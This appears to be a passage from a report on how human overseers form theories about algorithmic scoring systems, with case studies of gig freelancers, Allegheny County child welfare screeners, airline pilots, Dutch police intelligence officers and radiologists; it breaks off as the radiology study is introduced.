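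### Experimenting and holding back

Rahman found that freelancers responded to the hidden score in two main ways. Some experimented with ways to improve it, while others restricted what they did on the platform. Their response depended on whether they were high or low performers, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had fallen.

The clearest contrast is among highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income on the platform. Gaskell reports that those whose score had recently dropped tended to experiment to restore it, while those who had seen no drop tended to hold back to protect theirs. A plausible reason is that freelancers whose score has fallen have reason to doubt their current habits, while those whose score is intact have more to lose from trying anything new.

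The two responses overlapped. In Rahman's blog account, freelancers who depended on the platform and had lost points also tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, although the platform could suspend them for it. Gaskell counts this as a way of restricting activity. A freelancer could presumably experiment with some projects on the platform while moving others off it. Freelancers who didn't depend on the platform looked for other sources of work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

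Freelancers learn little about how the score works from either response. Like the claims overseer, a freelancer who accepts only safe clients never sees the results of the choices she avoids. One who experiments may lower her price, reply faster and pick different clients all in the same month, and then she won't know which change affected her score. With only a few projects a month, the formula might change before she finishes testing them one at a time.

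Rahman told an interviewer he was surprised that the best and most experienced freelancers had no particular advantage in working out the algorithm. One top-rated freelancer compared the score to a grade in a class where the student doesn't know the grading criteria. Even people whose scores had not changed were anxious. An auditor who asked the freelancers with the best records how TalentFinder's system worked would probably have heard no better an explanation than anyone else could give.

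### What workers can see

Some platforms show workers part of how they are scored. Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti (2022), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, interviewed 66 freelancers on a platform they call GigStars and collected the freelancers' profiles and 190 articles from the platform's blog. After a job, the client can leave a public rating of one to five stars and a private rating of one to ten on whether they would recommend the freelancer. Both count towards a score that the platform shows as a percentage, but the freelancer never sees the private rating.

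GigStars tells freelancers about some of the other factors that affect their scores, but not how much each one matters. For instance, having several long contracts open at once lowers the score, and so does having several past jobs without feedback. Suppose a freelancer with two long contracts open sees her score fall from 96% to 91% after a client publicly gave her five stars. The client may have privately given her a three, or the contracts may have lowered her score by five points. She knows that both would lower her score, but can't tell how much of the fall each caused. If she closes both contracts to be safe, she may lose steady work when the client's private rating was the cause.

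Bellesia and colleagues also found that some workers saw the score as a barrier, while others saw it as a source of visibility, an extension of themselves, or just a rule of the game. Newcomers, who need six completed and reviewed jobs before they get a score, tended to see it as a barrier and comply. They adjusted their behaviour to their own view of what the score could do for them only later. Much of what looks like a theory about the formula in workers' first months may therefore be caution.

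Some workers put less effort into understanding the system and more into influencing the people who supply its data. Bellesia and colleagues describe a study by Curchod and others in which eBay sellers tried to steer buyers' behaviour instead of adapting to the algorithm's procedures, which made their relationships with buyers less one-sided. A seller can do this without any theory of how eBay combines its ratings, as long as she believes that happier buyers will not harm her.

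Warehouse workers may know their target and still have trouble with how their work is measured. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon's fulfilment centres, based on interviews with 16 workers and observation of workers' online communities. Amazon tracks work there through productivity rates, handheld devices, and barcodes on products and workers' badges. The tracked figures didn't always match the work people had done, and somebody then had to sort out the difference. Workers also developed what they called "tricks" for dealing with the tracking.

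Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks using the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where employees made a game of beating their quotas. Winning relieved the boredom and gave them some satisfaction, but it also increased the company's output. On this view, such games give workers an illusion of real control over their day. What warehouse workers share in the online communities may be well founded when it concerns something they can watch, such as what a scanner registers, but it is weaker evidence about calculations they cannot see.

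Karen Levy's book, also covered in Vertesi's review, describes the other extreme: how American truckers deal with the electronic devices that log their hours. Leaving a device in a freezer overnight and tapping it lightly with a hammer will disable it permanently. A driver who tries this knows by morning whether it worked, and anyone he tells can repeat it. His theory of the device may be crude, but it is not superstitious in Rahman's sense.

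A hidden or coercive score does not always make people withdraw. Lix and Valentine studied a company whose freelancers became intensely engaged with an algorithmic ranking known as "karma". They helped one another and worked on the network's behalf, and this faded when the company dropped the ranking. But the same freelancers found the system opaque and coercive from day to day, so enthusiasm for a score is poor evidence that people understand it.

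### The case for workers' theories

Workers may be less confused than all this suggests. Many of their theories may still be "good enough" in DeVito and colleagues' sense, meaning useful to the people who hold them. Kelley Cotter, who studies what people know about algorithms, makes a related distinction between knowing that an algorithm does something and knowing how to get something done in a setting the algorithm controls. Someone can know a lot about how to get things done there while knowing little about what the algorithm does.

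Several studies support this view. Sutherland, Jarrahi and colleagues interviewed 20 online freelancers and 19 clients, and use the term "gig literacies" for the skills freelancers develop around a platform's demands. Cheon and Erickson cite research on food couriers who chose their tasks, hours and vehicles to suit the app, and relied on other couriers for the necessary knowledge. TalentFinder's history is also evidence, since the company replaced its original rating because freelancers understood it well enough to defeat it.

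A wrong theory of a score can still lead a worker to act sensibly. Suppose a score depends on client satisfaction and a dozen other things, and greater satisfaction never lowers it. Then pleasing clients is sensible whatever the formula. A freelancer who thinks private ratings count for 10% when they count for 60% will act much like one who knows the true weight. Her error might matter only when she has to choose between pleasing a client and, say, closing a long contract.

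Most of this evidence comes from interviews and observation, which can show that workers use a tactic and find it reasonable. Showing that the tactic raises their scores is harder, because it requires comparing similar workers who did and didn't use it, or having access to the formula. Workers who gave up and left are also harder to find and interview, so the surviving tactics may look better than they are. The case that workers have practical knowledge is therefore strongest where they can see results quickly, as the truckers could, or where the tactic works through something they understand well, such as what clients like.

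When workers act on what they have learned about a score, they can also prompt the company to change the system, which makes that knowledge less useful. TalentFinder hid its formula because people had learned to exploit the old one. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) ask whether platform workers inadvertently strengthen the systems they resist. They interviewed 37 managers of delivery platforms to explore the question. If a company closes each loophole it discovers, a tactic may stop working because it became popular, and the workers who learned it last will have the least time to benefit.

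A theory that is good enough for a freelancer may still mislead an overseer, such as a person who reviews the platform's decision to suspend her. (Some workers have a legal right to such a review.) An error about the weight of private ratings could determine what the reviewer decides, even though it barely affected the freelancer's choices. If he wrongly believes that private ratings count for 10%, he may see a column of five-star public ratings and conclude that the score is a mistake, or he may find one late delivery and accept it as the explanation.

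### Supervisors who are also scored

Frontline supervisors often oversee a scoring system and are themselves judged by its scores. Cheon and Erickson describe research on warehouses where algorithms score workers and managers discipline or dismiss them based on the scores. A manager who corrects a worker's record because the tracker missed an hour of real work is overseeing the tracker. If her employer also judges her by her team's figures, each correction affects her own evaluation.

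Other research suggests that such positions may be common. *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (CEC European Managers, 2026) cites a European survey in which 75% of participating workers reported constant time tracking, and two thirds faced monitoring of their communications and screens. The figures aren't specific to supervisors. *Lost in Automation?* (2025) looks at supervisors more directly, through 51 interviews with middle managers and shop-floor workers in three Spanish dark stores (shops that serve only online orders). It examines how algorithmic management affects relations at work rather than how many of the system's mistakes the managers catch.

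How well the studies of scored workers apply to overseers depends on which of an overseer's theories is in question. They apply fairly directly to her theory about her own score. If her employer evaluates her by criteria she can't see, she is in much the same position as the freelancers, and will probably change her behaviour without knowing whether the change helps. The evidence also gives some reason to doubt that seniority brings understanding, since long success on TalentFinder didn't.

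The studies of freelancers and warehouse workers apply less directly to an overseer's theory about the system she checks. Unlike a freelancer, she may be able to read documentation, question the vendor or compare hundreds of cases, so her theory might be better. She might also care less about getting it right, because her income doesn't depend on it. The claim that hidden scoring makes overseers miss more errors is an extrapolation, because these studies didn't measure that, though child welfare screeners in Allegheny County did fear that others would judge them on their overrides.

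The extrapolation is still worth taking seriously, because it takes very little to produce the effect. Suppose an overseer thinks an output is wrong with probability p. Correcting a real error does b units of good, changing a correct output does h units of harm, and she believes that any override costs her c units through her own score. She will override when

p × b − (1 − p) × h > c, or equivalently p > (h + c) / (b + h)

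If b and h are both 10 and c is zero, she overrides whenever she thinks an error is more likely than not. If she comes to believe that c is 6, she overrides only when she is more than 80% sure there is an error. Her belief could be superstition, and the employer might not count overrides at all.

Suppose the system makes 90 errors in a month. She is 90% sure that each of 40 outputs is wrong, and 60% sure that each of another 60 is wrong. Her confidence is accurate, so each group contains 36 errors.

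| | She thinks overrides cost her nothing | She thinks each override costs her 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 40 |
| Errors corrected | 72 | 36 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 72% | 90% |
| Share of all errors corrected | 80% | 40% |

A manager who sees only the overrides would think the worker had improved. Interviewing the worker about the system wouldn't reveal the problem either, because she understands it as well as before and could still point to the other 60 outputs if asked in confidence.

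### Reactivity in the records

An auditor can look for signs that an overseer's decisions are shaped by how the overseer is evaluated rather than by the cases. The auditor needs the override log, the dates on which overseers received their scores or reviews, and the history of who handled and edited each case. None of the following patterns is proof, and each has an ordinary explanation to rule out.

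| Pattern in the records | How reactivity could produce it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer makes fewer overrides after her own score falls | She blames the overrides for the fall | She is back to normal after an unusual month |
| Overrides become rarer and more often right | She corrects only the errors she is sure of | She has become more skilled, or the system has improved |
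| Many overseers' override rates sit just below 10% | They believe that a higher rate triggers a review | The employer has set an official limit |
| Hard cases move to colleagues, or wait until after a review date | She is protecting her score | The team has a specialist or a backlog |
| She edits an input and reruns the case until the output changes, and logs no override | She wants the right result without an override against her name | The original input was wrong |
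| Several overseers change their habits in the same week | A rumour about the scoring has gone round | A manager gave new instructions, or the cases changed |

The first pattern, in which an overseer overrides less after her score falls, is especially easy to misread. If an employer does penalise overrides, her score will tend to fall after a month in which she made unusually many, and she would probably have made fewer the next month anyway. The auditor should compare her with colleagues who had an equally busy month but had not yet received a score. If they carried on overriding and she stopped, the score is more likely to be the cause.

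An auditor can also compare similar cases from before and after a worker learns her score. Suppose an overseer overrode a certain kind of output in March, learned on April 1 that she had scored poorly, and then approved nearly identical outputs. The auditor can show her both sets of files and ask what was different. She may point to a detail that the log doesn't record. If she can't point to any difference, the auditor should ask how she thinks her employer evaluates her before asking anything more about the system.

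## Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Researchers can seldom say how wrong an overseer's theory is, because they don't know the system's real rules either. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is an exception. It has published how its child welfare risk model works and let researchers watch and question the staff who use the scores. A software fault also made some scores wrong for two and a half years, which gives a rough test of whether staff could resist a bad score.

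### The tool and its overseers

When someone reports a concern about a child, the county calls the report a referral. State law requires an investigation of every referral that alleges abuse. For most others, which typically concern neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the referral, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. An April 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services put the number of intake decisions at more than 80 a day.

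Since August 2016 a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, has helped staff decide which referrals to investigate. Its builders analysed nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 items of information from county records. The first version estimated each child's chances of being referred again and of being placed in foster care. It turned each estimate into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child on the referral. Later versions predict only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The county dropped the re-referral prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

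A call screener takes the call, looks up the people involved in the county's databases, enters the details and runs the tool. She then recommends screening in or out, and a supervisor makes the final decision. In the years most of the research covers, a foster care score of 18 or more made the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could still screen it out through an override process that included writing down the reasons. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

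Screeners and supervisors both oversee the tool, but only supervisors can override it. A screener who distrusts a score of 19 has to persuade a supervisor to put an override on record.

### Feeling prepared and knowing the model

Before the launch, staff attended a three-hour training session. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe it as a brief overview of risk modelling, how this model was built and how well it predicts. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), by Hornby Zeller Associates, the consultants the county hired to evaluate the launch, includes two surveys of the 21 screeners. Sixteen answered about two months after the launch, and 18 answered the following spring. All respondents said they were "adequately prepared to use the tool", but only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately,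 and 72% thought scores were occasionally wrong.

A screener may know how to run the tool and read the result but be mistaken about what goes into the score. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistaken ideas by observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for about 37.5 hours, when the tool was about five years old. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions.

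Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. Several remembered being shown how to run it, but few recalled anyone telling them which factors it used or how much each one counted. One screener asked the interviewer to explain the tool.

The two studies differ too much to show that staff forgot what they once knew. The consultants asked people how they felt in the first months of the first version. Kawakami and colleagues asked what people believed about a later version, which used different data to predict a different outcome. The staff had also changed, and four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

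### Beliefs compared with the model

Kawakami and colleagues compared what staff believed with the weights in the county's published methodology.

| Factor | What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals | Many thought that a large number always led to a higher score | Gave past referrals a positive weight, but a long history did not guarantee a high score |
| Age | Younger alleged victims score higher | Gave infants, toddlers and preschoolers more weight than teenagers |
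| Type of allegation | Some knew that it counted, while others were unsure or thought it made little difference | Had included broad categories of allegation since 2018 |
| Welfare records | A family that receives public benefits scores higher | Had stopped using these records by November 2018 |
| Number of children | The more people on the referral, the higher the score | Gave the number of children a negative weight, and the numbers of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators positive ones |

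Staff knew whether earlier referrals and age raised or lowered the score, and they could often predict scores accurately. Their mistakes about allegations, welfare records and children were structural, and each could mislead them in a different way.

A screener who thinks the score ignores the allegation will adjust for it herself. If the caller reports a parent's drug use, that may already have raised the score, in which case she will count it twice. She would still be right to consider the details, because the model receives only a category such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse", not a description of what the parent did. One worker who, unlike some colleagues, knew that allegations counted avoided going "super crazy" when entering them, to keep the score from rising unfairly.

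The belief that the model uses welfare records was true of its first version, and nobody seems to have made sure staff knew when this changed. One supervisor still described public assistance and criminal records as "the driving factor" of the score. Anyone who discounts high scores because she thinks they penalise families for claiming benefits is correcting for an input the model no longer has, though other records it uses may still be related to poverty.

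The effect of the number of children is easy to misjudge, because larger families also bring more adults into the referral. But even if each additional child lowers the scores, adding a child could raise the score staff saw, because the early versions displayed the highest score of any child. Suppose a referral names one child, who scores 12, and a screener then adds a sibling whose own history would earn a 15. Even if the extra child takes a point off both scores, the displayed score rises from 12 to 14. Staff who said that bigger families get higher scores may have been right about what the screen showed but wrong about the reason. Kawakami and colleagues could also check only the direction of most beliefs, and say it remains unclear how well staff judged the size of each effect.

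### Guessing games and reruns

Screeners had no explanation of how the tool scored families, so they taught themselves. They would read a family's history, bet on the score and then run the tool. This gave them quick feedback on their predictions, but not on whether the score was right for the family.

The official procedure gives each referral to one screener and one supervisor, but staff worked in an open office and discussed puzzling scores as a group. A supervisor described conversations about why a referral had scored 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. These discussions could bring in facts that one person had missed, but they could also spread a wrong explanation among the staff.

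Their best method was rerunning the tool. Staff would run the score without a relative, then add the relative back and run it again. This is much closer to an experiment than years of ordinary cases are, because the rest of the family stays the same. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. She then added new allegations of neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse to an old truancy referral, reran it, and saw the score rise.

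The method was limited because the tool reads from saved records, so staff could make only small changes without damaging the file. Adding a father also added his criminal record, earlier referrals and other children, so staff couldn't tell which of these had changed the score. Sometimes the result made no sense to them. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs. Such experiences led some staff to regard the tool as unreliable.

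Staff had far less chance to learn when the tool was wrong. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that before the county adopted the tool, screeners did not find out what happened to families after a recommendation, except perhaps in rare cases where a child died. Kawakami and colleagues found that feedback on decisions was still scarce. A screener could play the guessing game hundreds of times a year and almost never learn whether a family with a low score had come to harm.

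### Why the county withheld details

The county had published the model's factors online but deliberately told its own staff little about them. The tool's designers and administrators feared that staff who knew the weights would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that secrecy prevented this, since staff acted on their own theories of the weights anyway. The worker who held back on allegations did so only because they suspected that allegations affected the score.

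Many staff wanted to know more about the tool. In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed screeners and supervisors ten ideas for changing it. The staff strongly favoured ideas that would help them understand the score, influence it or give feedback on it.

The tool already had a feedback box, which staff filled in when they overrode a high score. Some had given up on it because they seldom got a useful reply, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score had been right. The box might have brought together evidence that individual screeners saw in pieces, but only if staff thought it worth their time to describe what looked wrong.

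### Agreement against their own judgement

Several screeners and supervisors felt they must not disagree with the tool too often. An analytics team held monthly meetings on how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Some staff had attended these meetings, and others had only heard about them. Nobody knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but staff believed they had exceeded it in some months. The overseers themselves faced opaque evaluation, and they responded much as TalentFinder's more cautious freelancers did, by avoiding behaviour they thought might count against them.

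One supervisor described screeners asking whether they had to send an investigator when the allegation was minor but the score was high. The supervisor would talk it through with them, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to write an explanation when they overrode the tool, which they found tedious. Investigators pushed the other way by complaining about needless visits. They couldn't see the score, so a supervisor could not easily explain why she had sent them.

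Staff did not always notice the tool's influence. One screener said the score had never caused her to change a recommendation, but during the observation she changed one from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, and said "I have to recommend it". The score was too low for the mandatory label. An auditor who relied only on interviews would have recorded that the tool did not influence her.

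Staff disagreed more fundamentally about what the score was for. They were mainly trying to decide whether a child was in danger now, while the tool estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. The county intended the tool to add that longer view. Some staff found it useful when they were undecided, but others rejected the idea of basing an investigation on a distant risk. One screener objected that only the county can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk that the tool predicts. One of these workers who overrides a high score may think the prediction is wrong, or may think it is right but irrelevant, and the log records an override in either case.

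### What staff did with wrong scores

The evidence so far suggests that staff misunderstood the tool and sometimes gave in to it. The best evidence in their favour comes from a software fault. When a screener ran the tool, some of its database queries wrongly returned a zero, so the score could leave out events that were on file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score staff saw with the one the model would have produced from correct data. It covered 11,802 referrals from the tool's first 17 months on which staff had a choice. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

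Staff treated referrals with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the number on the screen. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

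The investigators' findings also support the screeners. Among families that staff had screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. The investigators hadn't seen the scores, so they were not simply following them. However, they used many of the same records as the model, and nobody visited the families that staff had screened out.

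Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they treated these scores much like correct ones. They screened in 66% of all referrals with the mandatory label, and 57% of those labeled by mistake. So they overrode wrong labels somewhat more often than right ones, but still sent an investigator in most of the mislabeled cases. Some of those visits may have been justified on other grounds.

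Cheng and Chouldechova checked this with 14,475 referrals, controlling for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the month. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral whose score was too low than one whose score was right, and 4 points less likely to screen in one whose score was too high. Among referrals without the mandatory label, they found no clear effect of a score that was too high.

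The way the fault worked may explain part of this difference. When a query wrongly returned zero arrests, for example, the arrests were still in the records, and a screener who looked would find a reason for concern that the low score didn't reflect. To catch a score that is too high, she has to notice that something alarming is absent, or that the model left out something reassuring. Staff may also have preferred an unnecessary visit to a missed case of neglect.

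These results are encouraging, but they don't show that staff recognised the scores as wrong. A screener who ignored the score and decided only from the call and the records would investigate families with serious histories just as often when the fault lowered their scores, so she would seem good at spotting errors in these figures. Staff did pay some attention to the tool. Before the launch they screened in 58% of the referrals that the model would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But much of their apparent error-catching could come from forming their own view before considering the score.

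Which of these explanations is right makes little difference to the families, but it matters a great deal to anyone who relies on overseers to report that a system has gone wrong. The fault lasted from the launch until February 2019, and Cheng and Chouldechova say screeners were not aware of it. Staff compensated for its effects referral by referral without discovering the cause.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong when it differs from what the model should have produced. This comparison cannot detect errors in the model itself. If the model underestimates the danger to some group of children, its scores for them still count as correct as long as they were calculated properly.

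### Experience and race

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff coped well partly because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. That would be worrying, because those staff would eventually leave. Cheng and Chouldechova tested the idea by dividing 76 screeners into 11 seniors who had worked regularly before and after the launch, 16 juniors who had started later, and 49 temporary staff. When the score was too low and there was no mandatory label, the screen-in rate rose by effectively the same amount in all three groups, 14 percentage points for seniors and temporary staff and 15 for juniors.

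Seniors screened in more referrals than juniors at every score. Among similar referrals, each extra point on the score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point increase in a senior's chance of screening in the referral, and a 1.1 percentage point increase in a junior's. Juniors therefore followed the score slightly more closely, but the study had no good measure of which children were at risk, so it can't show who made better decisions.

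In the same data, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in referrals about Black children than referrals about white children with the same displayed score. An auditor who assumed that the displayed scores were right could misread this gap as staff bias. The fault had made scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. Once Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for whether each score was too high, too low or correct, the gap fell to 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They warn that the score may itself carry over racial bias from historical records, so this result doesn't show that race had no influence.

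Rittenhouse and colleagues compared referrals about Black and white children before and after the tool's launch to see whether it had changed racial gaps. They found that the gap in screening rates narrowed by 19%. Among children with the same score, it narrowed by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. For investigated referrals, the gap in removals within three months shrank by about 70%. Two of the three researchers had built the tool, which they disclose.

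These results are for staff and tool together, so we can't tell from them whether staff corrected the tool or the tool corrected staff. Another team, led by Hao-Fei Cheng, compared actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and credited workers with reducing disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that comparison purely theoretical, since the county never designed the tool to run without people. Neither comparison measures how many individual errors staff caught.

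### How context can make up for a wrong theory

Staff could hold mistaken beliefs about the tool and still have a good record with low scores, because a screener who knows a family's situation can recognise a wrong score without knowing how the tool produced it. Kawakami and colleagues saw several examples. In one, the score was high mainly because the referral included a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting and whom the tool had no information about, and staff screened the family in.

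Screeners also asked why the records looked as they did. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report adds to the count of earlier referrals. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise this pattern, which the model can't detect from the count alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that staff had access to the original records as well as the call. If the county had given them only the score and a summary of the faulty inputs, they might have trusted the summary and missed the same events as the model.

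This protection fails when nothing in the call or the file points to the error, for example when a neighbour reports a dirty kitchen and neither she nor the records mention violence in the home. It also fails when the screener and the model rely on the same misleading record, such as an old allegation entered against the wrong person.

A wrong theory can also lead a screener to dismiss a correct score. For example, a referral might score 19 after feuding parents have made six reports, and the screener might attribute the score to those reports and recommend screening it out. If most of the score comes from other records, such as a teenager's recent probation, she has dismissed a warning she should have investigated. Knowing about the dispute hurts her judgment here because it gives her a convincing reason not to look further.

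Other errors may look normal to her, just as a faulty score could look normal to the household worker. If a new fault set the number of children to zero for a large family, the negative weight on that number would no longer lower the score, so the score would be too high. A screener who believes that more children mean a higher score would expect a high score for that family and not notice the error.

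Context also helps staff least in judging long-range risk, where the county most wanted the tool's help. A caller can describe what happened this week, but staff have little direct evidence about the next two years and rarely learn how a case turned out. If the model misjudges long-range risk for a whole class of families, staff are unlikely to notice from their experience taking calls.

### How the county uses the tool now

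The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as still in use and says that it supports professional judgement without replacing it. The page links to the evaluations and to an outside ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. It says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the department's 2024 review described the predicted outcome more exactly as court-ordered removal from home. A new screener who read only the web page would start with a structural error about what the score predicts.

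The 2024 review also describes the rules then in force. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, staff see "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to screening the case in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, they see "low-risk protocol", and the default is to screen the case out. Supervisors can change either default, and the department says they regularly do.

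The low-risk protocol used to cover fewer families. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a version that applied only to scores below 11 with no child under 12, and that initially covered 4% of referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data end in 2017 and cover only the rule for high scores. Their most reassuring finding, that staff disregarded scores that were too low, therefore dates from when staff saw a score and had to decide for themselves. It may not hold now that many such referrals show no score and have "screen out" already selected.

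The department accepts that its staff understood little about how the tool calculates scores. In 2024 it planned to create a training module for new staff on the science behind the tool, study the tool's effect on child safety itself, and give staff individual feedback on overrides that might improve or weaken decisions. The feedback could give screeners some of the evidence they have lacked. But staff already believed the analytics team was counting their overrides, and they may take a message about a particular override as another warning to agree with the score.

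## Overseers of cockpits, police predictions, medical AI and software agents

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) found that most of the pilots they tested didn't know what the automation would do in some rare but dangerous situations. They had these gaps even though airline pilots have good conditions for learning how a system works. Airline pilots get far more training on their automation than the Allegheny screeners did, and they can usually see within seconds whether the aircraft is doing what they expected.

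### Pilots and the flight management system

An airliner's flight management system steers the aircraft along a route and controls its speed and altitude. Pilots enter targets, such as an altitude, and choose a mode, which determines how the system reaches those targets. The system also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, so pilots have to keep track of changes they didn't make.

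Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown with this kind of automation for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator, while an instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built problems into the flight and asked questions during quiet stretches. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had difficulty with seven less routine tasks.

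Just before takeoff, the instructor asked each of the 20 pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake by hand. That isn't enough below 64 knots, because the autothrottles, which set engine power automatically, will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects them. When asked about this directly, three of the 16 realised they had left out a step. Only four pilots gave the right answer unprompted, and one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottles was just standard procedure. Most of the others seem to have believed that moving the throttles gave them control of the engines, which is true above 64 knots.

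Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft was lined up with the runway. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't, though Sarter and Woods, in their discussion, give 14 as the number who suggested a method that wouldn't work. If air traffic control ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft, pilots would have no time to try one method after another.

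The researchers also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides the descent. The main sign of this was that some markers disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

Experienced pilots did much better than trainees on only three tasks. All 14 experienced pilots could program a temporary descent to avoid other traffic, for instance, but only one of the six trainees could. Ordinary flights give pilots practice at such tasks, but aborted takeoffs are rare, so a pilot can fly for years without discovering what she has misunderstood about them.

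The pilots were volunteers, and the takeoff question tested what they said rather than what they did. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand if necessary. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to move is unlikely to be ready when they do. The failure counts come from an early-1990s cockpit and can't be applied to current ones.

### Police staff who had to explain a crime map

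Unlike the pilots, who could have found the right answers in a manual, Dutch police staff who had to explain a computer's crime predictions had no such source. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes a 31-month study of these staff, with 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. Waardenburg later published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

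The Crime Anticipation System divided the country into small squares and predicted each week where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Of its 47 inputs, 19 described the population (such as average house price) and 28 described past crime (such as time since the last burglary). The system showed the results as coloured squares on a map.

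The police gave the map to intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously searched databases for their colleagues. They now had to explain the predictions to the managers who assigned patrols. One officer asked for the top three inputs behind each prediction. The data scientists supplied the full list of inputs but said that the algorithm didn't easily show why it had made a prediction. This is surprising for a logistic regression, because multiplying each input by its weight gives its contribution to the total, though these contributions are hard to interpret when inputs overlap.

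The officers therefore used police reports to guess at the reasons, and some of their guesses were plausible. They noticed that a burglary report often gives a range of times, such as 08:00 to 18:00, because the residents were out all day. They concluded that the system used the start of the range, which would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. When the officers suggested a different method, the data scientists replied that their own was the "only scientifically proven method".

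Other guesses were more doubtful. The officers deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. But the system's inputs already included recent burglaries, so an officer who deleted a prediction for that reason was counting the quiet week twice.

It was also hard to decide what to do about a prediction, because the square on the map looked the same whatever the reason for it. One officer explained that if a prediction came from past burglaries, he could suggest a patrol, but if it came from the area's wealth, it would be better to warn residents to improve their locks.

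Managers wanted more specific advice, so the officers added details such as outdated locks and possible suspects. The police had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, but the officers were now adding it back by hand.

Eventually they mostly stopped using the predictions. They had a spreadsheet tool built to summarise past crimes, formed their own view of what the police should do, and sometimes checked that view against the map. They gave managers one slide of advice that didn't name a source. The head of the intelligence department told them not to tell the managers which tools they used. The managers usually followed the advice, and one still credited the system with giving direction to police work. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, an earlier paper on intelligence officers and predictive policing, reports that police officers increasingly believed algorithmic decisions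 were objective, although the recommendations were largely the intelligence officers' own judgement.

Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that crime may have fallen for other reasons. She didn't compare the officers' advice with the map's predictions, so the officers may have done better or worse than the system. An auditor who saw only the software, the trained staff and the managers acting on advice would probably have thought the system was guiding patrols. The auditor would have had to compare the slides with the maps to find out that it wasn't.

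### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

An overseer who forms her own opinion of a case has to combine it with the system's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 radiologists did this when diagnosing chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. Some read the same X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

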